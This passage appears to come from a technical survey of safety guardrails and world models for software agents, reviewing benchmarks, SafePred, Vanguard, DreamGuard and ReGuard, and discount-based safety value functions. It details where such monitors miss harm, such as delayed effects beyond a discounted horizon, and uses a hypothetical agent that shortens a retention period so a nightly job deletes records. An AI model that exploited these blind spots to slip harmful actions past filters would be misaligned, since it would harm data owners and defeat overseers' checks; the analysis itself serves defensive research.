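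The score treats all changes as equally important, but a safety filter needs to predict only those that could break a constraint. One change the model missed was the creation of a new payment record, probably the one an accountant would most want to know about. Yet whether a model predicts that record may have little effect on its score. Overlap scores therefore give a rough idea of how well a model understands a system, but they don't estimate how often a filter would fail.

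In January 2026, GPT-5.1 scored 22% on World of Workflows at predicting the effects of a single action, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 31% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 32%. The models had descriptions of the tables and tools but not the business rules. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted far fewer changes than occurred. For a filter, missing an effect is more dangerous than predicting one that doesn't occur, because the filter can't reject an action for an effect the model left out.

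### How much the rules help

Low scores on World of Workflows could mean that the models lacked the rules or that they could not reason about them. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues designed CascadeBench, published in May 2026, to distinguish these two explanations. It uses invented tables, so a model cannot rely on having seen them in training. Each action sets off between three and seven rules on a live ServiceNow system, and the system's log provides the correct answer.

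They tested each model without the rules, with the relevant rules in its prompt, and as a "discovery agent" that could look up rules and records before it answered. The strict overlap scores from May 2026 were:

| Model | Without rules | Looks up the rules itself | Rules supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.9% | 32.0% | 40.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.3% | 29.7% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 | 9.8% | 32.1% | 41.8% |
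| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.4% | 31.2% | 41.4% |

Each model improved about 70% as much when it looked up the rules as when it was given them. This is encouraging for software agents, because much of what they need to know is written down. But an agent without permission to read this information is no better off than a model without the rules.

The benchmark also divides effects into three tiers of difficulty:

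- **Tier 1:** effects that follow from the definition of a table, such as default values in a new record.
- **Tier 2:** effects that spread to other tables through one or more business rules.
- **Tier 3:** cases in which several rules write different values to the same field, so that the result depends on the order in which the platform runs them.

For the same four models, the scores were:

| | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
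|---|---|---|---|
| Without rules | 56–58% | 0–4% | 0% |
| Looks up the rules itself | 63–66% | 62–65% | 47–55% |
| Rules supplied | 63–68% | 64–69% | 56–60% |

These figures are higher than the strict scores partly because the first two tiers give credit for naming the right field, even if the predicted value is wrong. The contrast within the top row is more informative, since it shows that without the rules, the models could predict what an action did to its own table but almost nothing that happened elsewhere. Cloudflare's engineers similarly missed effects elsewhere when they changed the database permissions.

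Having the rules was not enough for the model to forecast accurately. In the invoice case, it predicted 12 of the 16 changes made by the first two rules but only 3 of the 28 made by later ones. In the other case that the researchers examined by hand, its success rate fell from 85% to 4%. It often left out new records, and each omission made it miss 7 to 12 changes. When a rule looped over many records, the model tended to predict a change to just one. Two cases are too few to show how common these mistakes are, but the looping mistake would matter for a clean-up job, which typically loops over every file in a folder.

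Training a model on past changes is an alternative to giving it the rules. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues trained three smaller models on records from 64 simulated companies. When tested on data like the training data, with the rules supplied, Gemma-4-31B scored 91.6% and Qwen-3.6-27B scored 82.0%. On CascadeBench's unfamiliar tables, they scored 41.3% and 40.5%, only 3.3 and 1.5 points higher than without the training. Qwen-3.5-27B gained more from training, scoring 50.9% on those tables compared with 40.4% without it. A company that trained a model on its own system might therefore get good forecasts until an administrator changed the rules.

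### Errors that build up over simulated steps

Scores also fall when a model predicts the effects of several actions in a row. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues measured this on World of Workflows in May 2026, adding each prediction to the model's input before the next one. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 40% on one action and 11% on five. When it could look up rules and records at every step, it scored 45% and 20%. GPT-5 fell from 27% to 13% without lookups and from 29% to 15% with them.

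Compounding error, in which each wrong prediction makes the next one worse, may explain only part of the decline, since later actions in a sequence may also have effects that are harder to predict. The January results suggest that other factors matter too, because all three models scored higher on sequences of three actions than on sequences of two. No model listed every change correctly in any single-action case, but the models did so in 10% to 19% of four-action cases. Gupta and colleagues suggest that this was because the models did not receive the initial state of the database.

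*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) reports a cleaner test using Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and then carry them out at the same time. It compares a model's predictions at the fifth step when the model works from its own earlier predictions with those it makes when it receives the true board before each step. The fifth step is equally hard either way, so the difference is due to accumulated error.

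When GPT-6-Sol knew every player's orders, its score for placing armies and fleets accurately at the fifth step was 96% if it started from the true board and 83% if it started from its own predictions. GPT-6-Luna, another OpenAI model, fell from 92% to 66%. A version of Qwen3-8B trained on past games fell only from 98% to 94%, so training a model on the system it has to predict can greatly reduce the build-up of errors.

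Accuracy fell much more when the models knew only one player's orders and had to guess the rest. GPT-6-Sol then scored 87% when predicting from the true board and 54% when predicting from its own predictions, and the trained Qwen3-8B scored about the same. Even one step ahead, GPT-6-Sol predicted the entire board correctly in 40.5% of cases when it knew all the orders and in 7.5% when it knew only one player's. Larger models and longer histories did little to close this gap.

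A server also has several actors, such as administrators, customers and other agents. A filter with access to the job schedule can read some of their "orders" in advance, but not what an administrator will decide tomorrow. Lookahead over the next few scheduled jobs may therefore be much more reliable than lookahead that depends on what people do in the meantime.

An agent that plans with an unreliable model can also choose actions whose results the model overestimates. Ni and colleagues had an agent play Diplomacy inside a model's simulation and then replayed its orders in the real game. When the model had to guess the other players' orders, the agent usually did better in the simulation than in the real game. Letting the agent choose among more candidate moves raised its predicted results but not its actual results. Safety filters that plan with learned models face the same risk.

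### Agents that do not run a simulation

An agent gains nothing from a perfect world model if it never consults it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave agents the option of trying a move in an exact simulator of their environment and seeing the result before acting. The tasks were two grid puzzles, navigation through a simulated building and control of a robot arm. Because the simulator was exact, any failure to benefit from it came from how the agent used it.

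Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator at least once in nearly all tasks, GPT-5-mini in 61%, GPT-5 in 21%, GPT-4o in 18% and Qwen2.5-VL-7B in 7%. Access to the simulator rarely improved success rates. GPT-5's average rose from 47% to 48%, and GPT-5-mini's from 41% to 43%. The averages of the other seven models stayed the same or fell, and Llama-4-Maverick's dropped from 35% to 27%.

One result was more encouraging than the average. GPT-5's success rate in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, rose from 6% to 14% with the simulator. That is still low, but looking ahead should help most in this kind of task, because a player who pushes a box into the wrong corner can never get it out and may not notice the mistake for many moves.

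Agents required to simulate every action did worse on average than agents with no simulator. Agents that used the simulator often got stuck in loops, planned the same steps repeatedly, or misread the results. Many used it to confirm a single idea instead of comparing alternatives. Agents that made more simulator calls failed more often, although this may be partly because they made more calls when they were already confused.

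The study tested GPT-5 and older models but not Claude or Gemini, so its results may not hold for the models of late 2026. The results also apply to agents that decide when to simulate and how to interpret the result. A safety filter makes both decisions instead of the agent, which is one reason to build guardrails that run such predictions automatically. The guardrail still has to interpret the simulation correctly, and any errors in the world model can still make its predictions wrong.

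### Finding the rules by experiment

An agent can try to work out a system's hidden rules from the results of its actions. Gao, Guo and colleagues describe one such method, WorldAbduct, in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (October 2026). After a practice run, a model looks for results that the known rules cannot explain and proposes a hidden rule that would explain them. An agent then tests the proposal with new actions in a clean copy of the system, and only confirmed rules go into a permanent record.

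In one case, the model guessed that the system raised an asset's recorded cost only if it exceeded $10,000. The agent tried cheaper assets, found that their costs changed too, and concluded that the system changed every asset's cost when someone created its record. Across four models, the agents tested 64 proposals. They accepted 50 unchanged and 8 after a revision, and left 6 unresolved. A manual check of the 54 recorded rules found 49 fully correct and 5 partly correct.

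Gao and colleagues then tested the agents on 20 World of Workflows jobs that they had not used for practice. The full system also keeps track of the current state and uses ordinary code to block actions that break a known policy. The share of jobs completed with all constraints kept, as of October 2026, was:

| Model | Plain agent | Full system with learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 35% | 65% |
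| Kimi-K3 | 20% | 70% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 35% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 25% | 80% |

Most of the improvement seems to come from the learned rules. Without them, the full system's score with GLM-5.3-Flash dropped from 75% to 40%, close to the plain agent's 35%.

The plain agents did much better than the January models, which scored between 2% and 8%. Newer models are probably part of the reason, but we cannot tell from the scores how large the progress was, because the set-up was different and each of the 20 jobs is worth five points. The test jobs were also variants of the practice jobs, so the learned rules were likely to be relevant, which would not always be true of a new job in a real company.

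Rules also change after an agent has learned them. In September 2026, Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues tested agents on a small ServiceNow system with nine tables and 25 rules in *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*. The agents explored the system and wrote down the rules they found. The researchers then changed one rule, added another and finally switched one off. Agents that answered from their own notes scored 90% with Gemma-4-31B, 79% with Qwen-3.6-27B and 76% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These scores were 7 to 9 points higher than those of agents that looked up the rules for every question. All three are far above the CascadeBench scores, but this system was simpler and the agents could read the rule definitions while they explored.

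All three models detected the changed rule and the added one, but none removed the deleted rule from its notes. That rule had calculated the total price of an order line from its quantity and unit cost. Each model edited one of those fields, saw no new total, and read a list of active rules that no longer included this one, but still kept predicting the total. Mishra and colleagues point out that the agent's procedure never compared predicted effects with observed ones, so nothing drew attention to an effect that failed to appear.

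A mistake like this could make a harmful action look safe. Suppose an agent has noted that a nightly job backs up a folder, and an administrator later turns that job off. If the agent relied on its notes to look ahead, it would predict that anything deleted from the folder could be restored the next day.

### Long chains and long delays

None of the ServiceNow tests shows whether a model can foresee an effect that occurs hours later. They test long chains of effects, but even a chain of six rules can finish moments after the action. The retention change involved only one job, but its effect took 11 hours to appear.

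For World of Workflows, Gupta and colleagues recorded all the changes between one state and the next, including those from workflows that run in the background. They do not say how long they waited for such workflows to finish, and neither do Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues, whose training data include actions that start a timer, which can later escalate a support request that nobody has resolved. The log would include the start of the timer, but the escalation only if the recording continued until the time ran out. They also did not score background and scheduled effects separately. In Mishra and colleagues' system, the rules run as part of saving a record, so every effect is immediate.

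The delayed effects that Gao and colleagues discuss are those an agent notices several actions later. In Qian and colleagues' tasks, the simulator predicts the results of moves one by one, and no time passes between moves.

A short recording period can even give the wrong forecast a higher score. Suppose a benchmark included the retention change and stopped recording after one minute. The log would contain only the change from 90 days to 9. A model that predicted only this change would score 100%, while one that also predicted the deletion of 81 days of records would score close to zero.

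Agents that learn by experiment can also miss delayed effects. Mishra and colleagues told their agents to record that a field had no effect once they had tried enough changes to it, and then to stop testing it. This was sensible because every effect in their system was immediate. On a server with nightly jobs, an agent that followed the same instruction in the afternoon could wrongly record that the retention setting had no effect.

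Ni and colleagues used trading records from Polymarket, a market where people bet on future events, to test how well models forecast price changes over the next five minutes, hour or day. Models without special training overestimated the chance that the price would stay the same, and the error grew with the length of the forecast. A small model trained on examples of all three lengths gave accurate probabilities for each, so training may correct the bias where a company has enough records.

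A trade begins to affect the price at once, so this did not test effects that start only when a job runs. But if models have a similar bias when they predict the state of a server, a filter that looked further ahead in clock time would be more likely to approve a harmful change, because it would underestimate how much would happen overnight.

A more direct test could use a copy of a server whose clock researchers can move forward. An agent would change a setting, and researchers would then advance the clock through several runs of every scheduled job. The score would count only changes that appeared after the agent had finished. Researchers would have to advance the clock by weeks to catch a case like the 60-day setting.

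## Guardrails that estimate risk beyond the steps they simulate

A guardrail can simulate a single step and still account for later harm if it has another way to estimate what follows. A terminal set is the strictest such estimate, but developers of software agents rarely have the proof it requires and have tried two substitutes. Some ask a language model to describe an action's long-term consequences in words. Others train a model to produce a number that summarises everything after the next step. In both cases, safety depends on whether every approved action leaves the system a safe way to continue.

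### A long-term forecast in words

*SAFEPRED* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a guardrail for agents that operate a desktop computer or a browser. The paper opens with the example of an agent that changes a computer's main copy of Python to get one project running. The project works, but the package manager and other services that relied on the old version break, and the owner may have to reinstall the operating system.

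Before each action, SafePred gives a language model six inputs: the current screen as text, the proposed action, the user's task, a list of safety policies, up to seven recent steps and the agent's current plan. In a single response, the model then does the following:

1. It predicts what the action will change on the screen.
2. It predicts the long-term effect: whether the action advances or stalls the task, creates obstacles that nobody can undo, or departs from the user's goal.
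3. It lists the policies that the action would violate, with reasons.
4. If it finds a violation, it suggests a safer way to do the task.

A fixed rule turns the violations into a risk score. In the published cases, harmful actions scored 0.8 against a threshold of 0.7. The agent then receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. The SafePred algorithm limits the number of attempts but includes no backup policy for when they all fail.

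Chen and colleagues judge long-term risk from the current state and a written policy instead of simulating several steps, because they consider this more reliable. Errors build up in a longer simulation, and an attacker or a change in the environment can introduce a new risk at any point.

A forecast in words also isn't tied to a fixed time step, so a model could write "this will delete older invoices" without simulating the ten hours before the clean-up job runs. But it would have to guess, because SafePred's inputs do not include the job schedule or the list of files that the setting covers. The prompt is also mainly about how an action will affect the task, although it mentions irreversible changes such as file deletion. In the invoice case, deleting the invoices accomplished the task, which was to cut storage costs.

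### What SafePred's tests measured

The main tests used GPT-4o as the agent on 100 desktop tasks from the OS-Harm benchmark and 84 web tasks from the WASP benchmark, in which the agent comes across malicious instructions. HarmonyGuard, the strongest rival on most measures, judges actions without predicting their consequences.

| | Followed policies, OS-Harm | Completed task, OS-Harm | Followed policies, WASP | Completed task, WASP |
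|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

These are large improvements, especially on WASP. But Chen and colleagues classify every WASP attack as a short-term risk, so the evidence about long-term risk comes from 44 of the OS-Harm tasks. These are two versions each of 22 tasks, such as fixing a program or sending a spreadsheet.

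The unprotected agent already followed the policies in 93.2% of these tasks, which is consistent with 3 failures in 44, and SafePred had none. If three failures were randomly distributed across two sets of 44 runs, all three would be in the unprotected set about 12% of the time, so the difference could easily be chance. With a short safety prompt and no prediction, the agent also followed the policies in 100% of tasks, but it completed only one task.

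The paper reports a 35.0% completion rate for SafePred on the 44 long-term tasks, compared with 22.7% (10 tasks) for the unprotected agent. No whole number of successes out of 44 gives 35.0%, since 15 would be 34.1% and 16 would be 36.4%. The figure matches SafePred's rate on all 100 tasks. Of those 35 successes, 24 were on the 56 short-term tasks, which leaves 11 of the 44 long-term tasks, or 25.0%.

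The same figure appears in the test of SafePred's components. Without the long-term prediction, the agent completed 10 of the 44 long-term tasks (22.7%) and violated the policies in 3. The long-term prediction therefore accounts for one more completed task and three fewer violations. Removing the short-term prediction or either kind of guidance reduced completed tasks to between 7 and 9, so every other component contributed more to task completion than the long-term prediction did.

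The researchers chose these tasks because the agent might do something whose danger is hard to see, such as writing insecure code. A language model judged from the record whether the agent had followed the policies, and no delayed harm had to occur in any of the tasks. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that existing benchmarks lack delayed and cumulative harms, which makes foresight difficult to test directly.

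SafePred also used nearly twice as many tokens as the unprotected agent and took about three times as long. The researchers trained a smaller version, SafePred-8B, on 1,575 examples of larger models' predictions. It followed the policies in 94% of the OS-Harm tasks, but its training examples also came from OS-Harm, so the result is weak evidence of how it would do elsewhere.

### Forecasting the agent's next moves

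*JANUS* (Xiong, Hao and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model, Vanguard, to read the run so far and describe in a few sentences what the agent will probably do next. Vanguard then reads this forecast and labels the run safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Only an "unsafe" label stops the agent.

During training, half of the reward for a forecast depends on how closely it matches what the agent did next, and half on how well it helps the model choose the right label. Training with only the first half doubled the average rate of successful attacks on three benchmarks, and training with only the second raised it by 79%. The 75,180 training examples came from simulated runs in which a language model generated the tools' responses.

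On LPS-Bench, which tests planning over many steps, Vanguard cut unsafe outcomes from 84.2% without a guard to 7.5%, compared with 32.3% for the best rival. The written forecast helped, since the figure rose to 16.3% when Vanguard did not produce one at run time. But when Vanguard could see only the first quarter of each run, 49.8% of runs ended unsafely, so much of its success comes from detecting danger later in the run.

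Xiong and colleagues also replaced the forecast with a summary of what actually happened next. Unsafe outcomes fell only a little further, to 5.3%, so Vanguard's forecasts were already nearly as useful as an accurate summary. But even an accurate summary covers only the rest of the agent's run. In the invoice case, a perfect forecast would include the agent restarting the service, running the tests and reporting success, but not the clean-up job.

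The guardrail in *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compresses the run so far into a fixed-size summary made of numbers instead of words. It predicts how the proposed action will change that summary, then derives two scores, which estimate whether the action is harmful in itself and whether the run is heading towards a harmful action. A decision takes about 25 milliseconds, compared with 7 seconds or more for SafePred in the same tests.

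The second score is trained on labels with a short horizon. The label is 1 at the harmful step and one step before it, 0.51 two steps before, 0.26 three steps before, and 0 at all earlier steps. A run that is 20 steps from a harmful step therefore gets the same label as a safe run.

On SafetyDrift, a benchmark in which risk builds over several steps, DreamGuard stopped 96.3% of unsafe runs before the harmful action, on average 3.6 steps ahead. It interrupted 3.7% of safe runs. The warnings came slightly earlier than expected from the labels, possibly because DreamGuard was also trained on SafetyDrift and the runs resemble one another. The comparison with other methods is less certain, because most of their timing figures are consistent with a set of 31 unsafe runs, while DreamGuard's is consistent with 27.

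In a separate test with DreamGuard, a live agent avoided harm in 35 of 48 unsafe cases and completed 47 of 52 harmless tasks. Without a guardrail, the agent avoided harm in 9 cases and completed 49 tasks. With SafePred, it avoided harm in 20 cases and completed 35 tasks. On SafetyDrift, SafePred flagged 37.0% of unsafe runs and 44.4% of safe ones, which is no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues had to adapt SafePred from screens to recorded tool calls, which may have hurt its performance.

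DreamGuard's thresholds come from a set of safe runs and limit how often it raises a false alarm on similar runs, but not how often it misses a real danger. It can stop an action it flags but cannot suggest a replacement, which Lin and colleagues list as a limitation.

### A value for everything after the next step

Pandya and colleagues base their guardrail, ReGuard, on control theory. It starts from a failure margin, $\ell(x)$, which measures how far state $x$ is from breaking a constraint. The margin is positive in safe states and negative once the system has failed. For a car, it can be the distance to the nearest obstacle, and for a shopping agent, the budget minus the total in the cart.

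The safety value function then gives the smallest margin the system will ever have if the agent does its best to stay safe from now on:

$$V(x) = \max_{\pi} \, \min_{t \ge 0} \, \ell(x_t).$$

The minimum selects the worst future moment, and the maximum selects the policy $\pi$ that makes that moment as mild as possible. If $V(x)$ is negative, $x$ is irrecoverable, meaning the system will fail whatever the agent does.

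Suppose a cart holds five items at \$20 and five at \$8, for a total of \$140. The agent can remove only five items and must meet a \$50 budget at checkout. If it removes a \$20 item first, it can still remove the other four and finish at \$40, so the value is +10. If it removes an \$8 item first, the lowest total it can reach is \$52, so the value is already −2 before checkout because the agent can no longer meet the budget.

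The filter needs to look only one step ahead. It allows an action if the value after the action is positive. Otherwise, it uses the fallback policy, which always chooses the action with the highest value.

If the value function is exact, the states where it is at least zero meet all the conditions for a terminal set. From any such state, some policy keeps the margin at or above zero forever. The rest of that policy still does so after its first action, so the next state's value is also at least zero. The fallback policy can therefore keep the system in the set indefinitely. No larger set would work, because every state outside this one leads to failure.

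### Learning the value from simulated outcomes

A computer can calculate the value function on a grid for a car with three or four state variables. The computation required grows exponentially with the number of variables, so Pandya and colleagues train a language model with one billion parameters to estimate the function. During training, the model tries actions in a simulator, which returns the failure margin after each one. The model's estimate for the action is then adjusted towards that margin and the model's estimate for the next state.

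An action therefore gets a low value only if training runs that included it, or something similar, later failed. Suppose a simulated server shuts down as soon as the agent reports that it has finished. The clean-up job never runs, no margin turns negative, and the model learns that lowering the retention period is harmless. More training in the same simulator would only reinforce this error.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) face a milder form of this problem with walking robots in *λ-Reachability*. They treat a robot that is safe at the end of a recorded run as safe forever, and warn that this can bias the labels. They also note that the usual method passes information back only one step per update. In the support-records example, where the deletion comes 1,320 steps after the change, information about the deletion would need 1,320 updates to reach the action responsible. Their method uses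 the worst margin over a longer stretch of each run, 100 steps on average at their main setting, but it still cannot use anything that happens after the recording ends.

Pandya and colleagues name the lack of suitable simulators as a limitation of their approach. For many agents, nobody has a simulator that reliably labels outcomes as safe or unsafe.

### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the main experiment, ReGuard steered a simulated car past two obstacles. The car moved at a constant speed, so it could not stop, and the guardrail read only a text description of the scene. Each guardrail first drove the car by itself:

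| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Same method, with direct access to the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Model trained on another model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, no extra training | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o, no extra training | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Training on real outcomes made a small model much better at this task than far larger ones. The larger models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 had little time to reason, so current models might do better.

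The researchers then let other language models drive and used each guardrail as a filter. One competing guardrail had a monitor that recognised only actions that would cause a crash at the next step. The researchers paired this monitor with a fallback policy that had reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove alone, but the combination barely improved the drivers' success, because the monitor often detected the danger too late to steer away. ReGuard learns its monitor and fallback policy together, so it usually intervenes while the fallback can still work.

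In the shopping experiment, the agent had to get the total price of a cart of up to ten items under \$50 by removing at most five of them. ReGuard succeeded with 7 of 8 starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any extra training. The small model ReGuard is based on succeeded with 5. Eight carts are too few to show much more than that the method can work on a web page.

In the last experiment, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. When ReGuard gave advice only in danger, the driver's failure rate fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. With a driver that responded only to urgent warnings, the rate fell from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering direction, so the experiment mainly tested whether it could persuade the driver at the right moment.

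### How discounting brings the horizon back

The value function covers an infinite horizon, but the equation that Pandya and colleagues use to learn it relates each state's value only to the next state's. Without a change to the equation, learning might never reach the correct values. Suppose a server cycles forever through safe states that all have a margin of 1. The equation requires each state's value to be the smaller of its own margin and the next state's value. The correct value is 1, but a value of 0.3 in every state also satisfies the equation, and so does −5. If a model starts with one of these wrong values, the equation won't correct it.

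The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard solution, a discount factor $\gamma$ slightly below 1, which gives the equation a single solution that learning can reach. Fisac and colleagues introduced it for safety values in 2019, according to *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In Pandya and colleagues' version, the value of taking action $u$ in state $x$ and arriving at $x'$ is

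$$Q(x,u) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(x') + \gamma \min\Bigl\{\ell(x'),\; \max_{u'} Q(x',u')\Bigr\}.$$

Suppose the margin is +1 in every safe state and −1 at failure, and the system will fail after exactly $k$ more actions, whatever the agent does. Write $q_k$ for the value of the current action. If the action causes the failure directly, both terms are negative and $q_1 = -1$. Otherwise the next state is still safe, and the equation becomes

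$$q_k = (1-\gamma) + \gamma\, q_{k-1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 1 - q_k = \gamma\,(1 - q_{k-1}).$$

The gap between the value and 1 shrinks by a factor of $\gamma$ with each step away from the failure. It starts at 2, which gives

$$q_k = 1 - 2\gamma^{k-1}.$$

If the value belongs to the state instead of the action, the count shifts by one and the result is $1 - 2\gamma^{k}$. Either way, the value is negative only while the power of $\gamma$ is greater than one half. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the setting Pandya and colleagues use, the value is negative up to 69 actions before the failure. At 70 actions, it is slightly positive, so the filter passes the action even though failure is certain.

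Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* that the discount factor can be read as the chance that the run continues after each step. At 0.99, the model learns as if every run had a 1% chance of ending at each step. With margins of 1 and −1, it flags an action only if the failure would probably happen before such a run ended.

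| $\gamma$ | Earliest warning, in actions before failure |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 6,932 |

The filter would need $\gamma$ above about 0.99947 to reject the change to the support records, which comes 1,320 steps before the deletion. With $\gamma$ at 0.99, the value of that change is 0.9999965. An exact calculation could still distinguish this from 1, but a neural network's errors would be larger than the difference.

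Making the failure more severe lengthens the warning surprisingly little. With a margin of −100 at failure, the warning comes 460 actions ahead instead of 69. For it to come 1,320 actions ahead, the margin would have to be about −572,000. That is almost the same as the penalty Thomas and colleagues' method required for this delay, because in both cases the discount shrinks the harm by the same factor at each step. A milder failure shortens the warning, and with a margin of −0.1 it comes at most 10 actions ahead.

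Researchers often start with a low $\gamma$ and raise it during training. *λ-Reachability* reports that the original method raises it towards 1. The paper's own version of that method raises it from 0.9 to 0.99, which extends the warning from 7 steps to 69. Pandya and colleagues report a fixed value of 0.99, except between the words of a single response, where they set $\gamma$ to 1 because otherwise one 50-token sentence would use up most of the horizon.

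A higher $\gamma$ also slows learning. Each full round of updates is guaranteed only to reduce the error to $\gamma$ times its previous size, so halving the error can take 69 rounds when $\gamma$ is 0.99 and more than 6,900 when it is 0.9999.

Other equations avoid this trade-off or replace it with another. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues, 2026) proposes a discounted rule that keeps the boundary between safe and unsafe states in the right place, and its numerical results agree closely with exact solutions. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) presents a method that needs no discount, but only because it solves the problem up to a fixed final time, which is an ordinary finite horizon.

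### When discounting errs on the safe side

In the driving experiments, ReGuard had to reach a goal as well as avoid obstacles, and this reverses the effect of discounting. Suppose the goal also has a margin, which is −1 until the car arrives and +1 when it does. In Pandya and colleagues' equation for this case, a car that can reach the goal safely in $k$ actions has a value of $2\gamma^{k-1} - 1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this value is negative if the goal is more than 69 actions away, so the goal looks out of reach. A car that is bound to crash first has a value of −1 however distant the crash is.

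The filter is now too conservative about distant goals instead of too permissive about distant failures. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues prove more generally that the discounted method, when solved exactly, never approves a state from which the system cannot reach its goal safely. The method becomes less conservative as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

If the goal were a terminal set, a positive value would mean that the system could get there safely and then stay safe under its backup policy. A predictive safety filter imposes the same condition on its plans, but requires them to reach the set within a fixed number of steps. In the driving experiment, however, the goal was the end of the track, where the simulation stopped.

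None of the experiments came close to the 69-action limit. In the published example, the goal is 90 metres away and the car covers about 5 metres per decision, so it needs about 18 decisions. The shopping agent had five decisions. These tests support the claim that a learned value can estimate risk several steps ahead, but they do not show how it would perform when consequences are delayed by hours.

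### Whether a safe continuation exists

SafePred, Vanguard and DreamGuard approve an action when they predict no serious harm. They do not check whether a safe continuation exists, and none of them has a backup policy that would need to work after the action. When SafePred approves an action, a language model has found no policy that the action would break.

An exact value function without discounting would provide the guarantee, but Pandya and colleagues state that their learned version does not. In the driving experiments, some actions led to a crash even though ReGuard's own fallback policy took over afterwards. ReGuard classified only 56% of these actions as unsafe and allowed the rest because it overestimated what the fallback could do.

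Another gap arises because Pandya and colleagues' definition averages the value over the possible next states. Suppose an action has a 40% chance of making failure unavoidable, with a value of −1, and a 60% chance of lasting safety, with a value of +1. The average is 0.2, so the filter passes the action. The stricter definition in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* assumes the worst disturbance at every step and would give the action a value of −1.

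A learned value can still be useful inside a filter that has a guarantee. Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues treat their learned policy as untrusted and have a supervisor check its proposals against a model of the system before relying on them. On a server, the policy might propose restoring the old retention period before 02:00. The supervisor would then need the job schedule, an accurate simulator and a terminal set to confirm that the clean-up job will read the restored value and that the server will stay safe from then on.

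## What happens after the agent stops acting

The proof of recursive feasibility adds one more backup action at every step, forever. A car's controller can supply those actions for as long as the car is switched on, but a software agent can't supply them after it reports that the task is complete, because its session ends. From then on, its backup policy is inaction unless a person or another program takes over.

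Meanwhile the server keeps changing as jobs run, programs retry failed requests and other people do their work. Write $g(x)$ for the state that follows $x$ when the agent does nothing, and $g^k(x)$ for the state after $k$ such steps. The states from which inaction is good enough are

$$\mathcal{T}_\varnothing = \{\,x : g^k(x) \in \mathbb{X} \text{ for all } k \ge 0\,\}.$$

If a state stays safe forever under inaction, so does the state one step later, and an agent can always do nothing. The set of such states therefore meets the three conditions for a terminal set, and it is the largest one with inaction as its backup policy. As with delayed actions, $x$ has to be the augmented state, or the set would not account for queued jobs. In the invoice case, the server left this set at 16:10, when the agent lowered the retention period, although it broke no constraint until 02:00.

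### Comparing an action with doing nothing

Researchers who study side effects encountered the same problem when training agents with rewards. The reward for a task usually leaves out the damage an agent could do along the way. Since nobody can list every kind of damage, these researchers add a general penalty for changing the environment. The penalty is based on a comparison between the current state and a reference state, called the baseline.

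One possible baseline is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing at the last step. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) explains that this baseline can miss delayed effects. Suppose an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. One step later the vase is falling but intact, so there is little to penalise. When it hits the ground, it would have broken whether or not the agent did anything at that step, so the agent is never penalised for breaking it.

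The usual fix is an inaction rollout, which simulates what happens if the agent does nothing more. The penalty compares two rollouts, one starting from the state after the agent's action and the other from the state that doing nothing would have produced. The vase breaks only in the first, so the agent receives the penalty for breaking it as soon as it lets go.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the two rollouts at every later step. Let $R(x;y)$ measure how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$, from 0 for impossible to 1. The rollout value of a state $s$ is

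$$RV_y(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R\bigl(g^k(s);\, y\bigr).$$

In words, the agent does nothing for $k$ steps, and $R$ then measures whether it could still reach $y$. The formula averages the results over all $k$, with less weight on later ones. If $s$ is the state after the action and $s'$ the state after doing nothing instead, the penalty is the average loss over all states $y$:

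$$d(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{y} \max\bigl(RV_y(s') - RV_y(s),\, 0\bigr).$$

The sum runs forever, but the discount factor limits how far ahead it is useful. Suppose the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, and the vase will fall off and break after $m$ steps. Until then the agent could still pick it up, so states with an intact vase become unreachable only at step $m$. If $R$ is not discounted, the loss for each of those states is $\gamma^m$. With $\gamma = 0.996$ and the 1,320 steps of the support-records example, the penalty is about 0.5% of the penalty for destroying the records immediately.

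### The delayed shutdown

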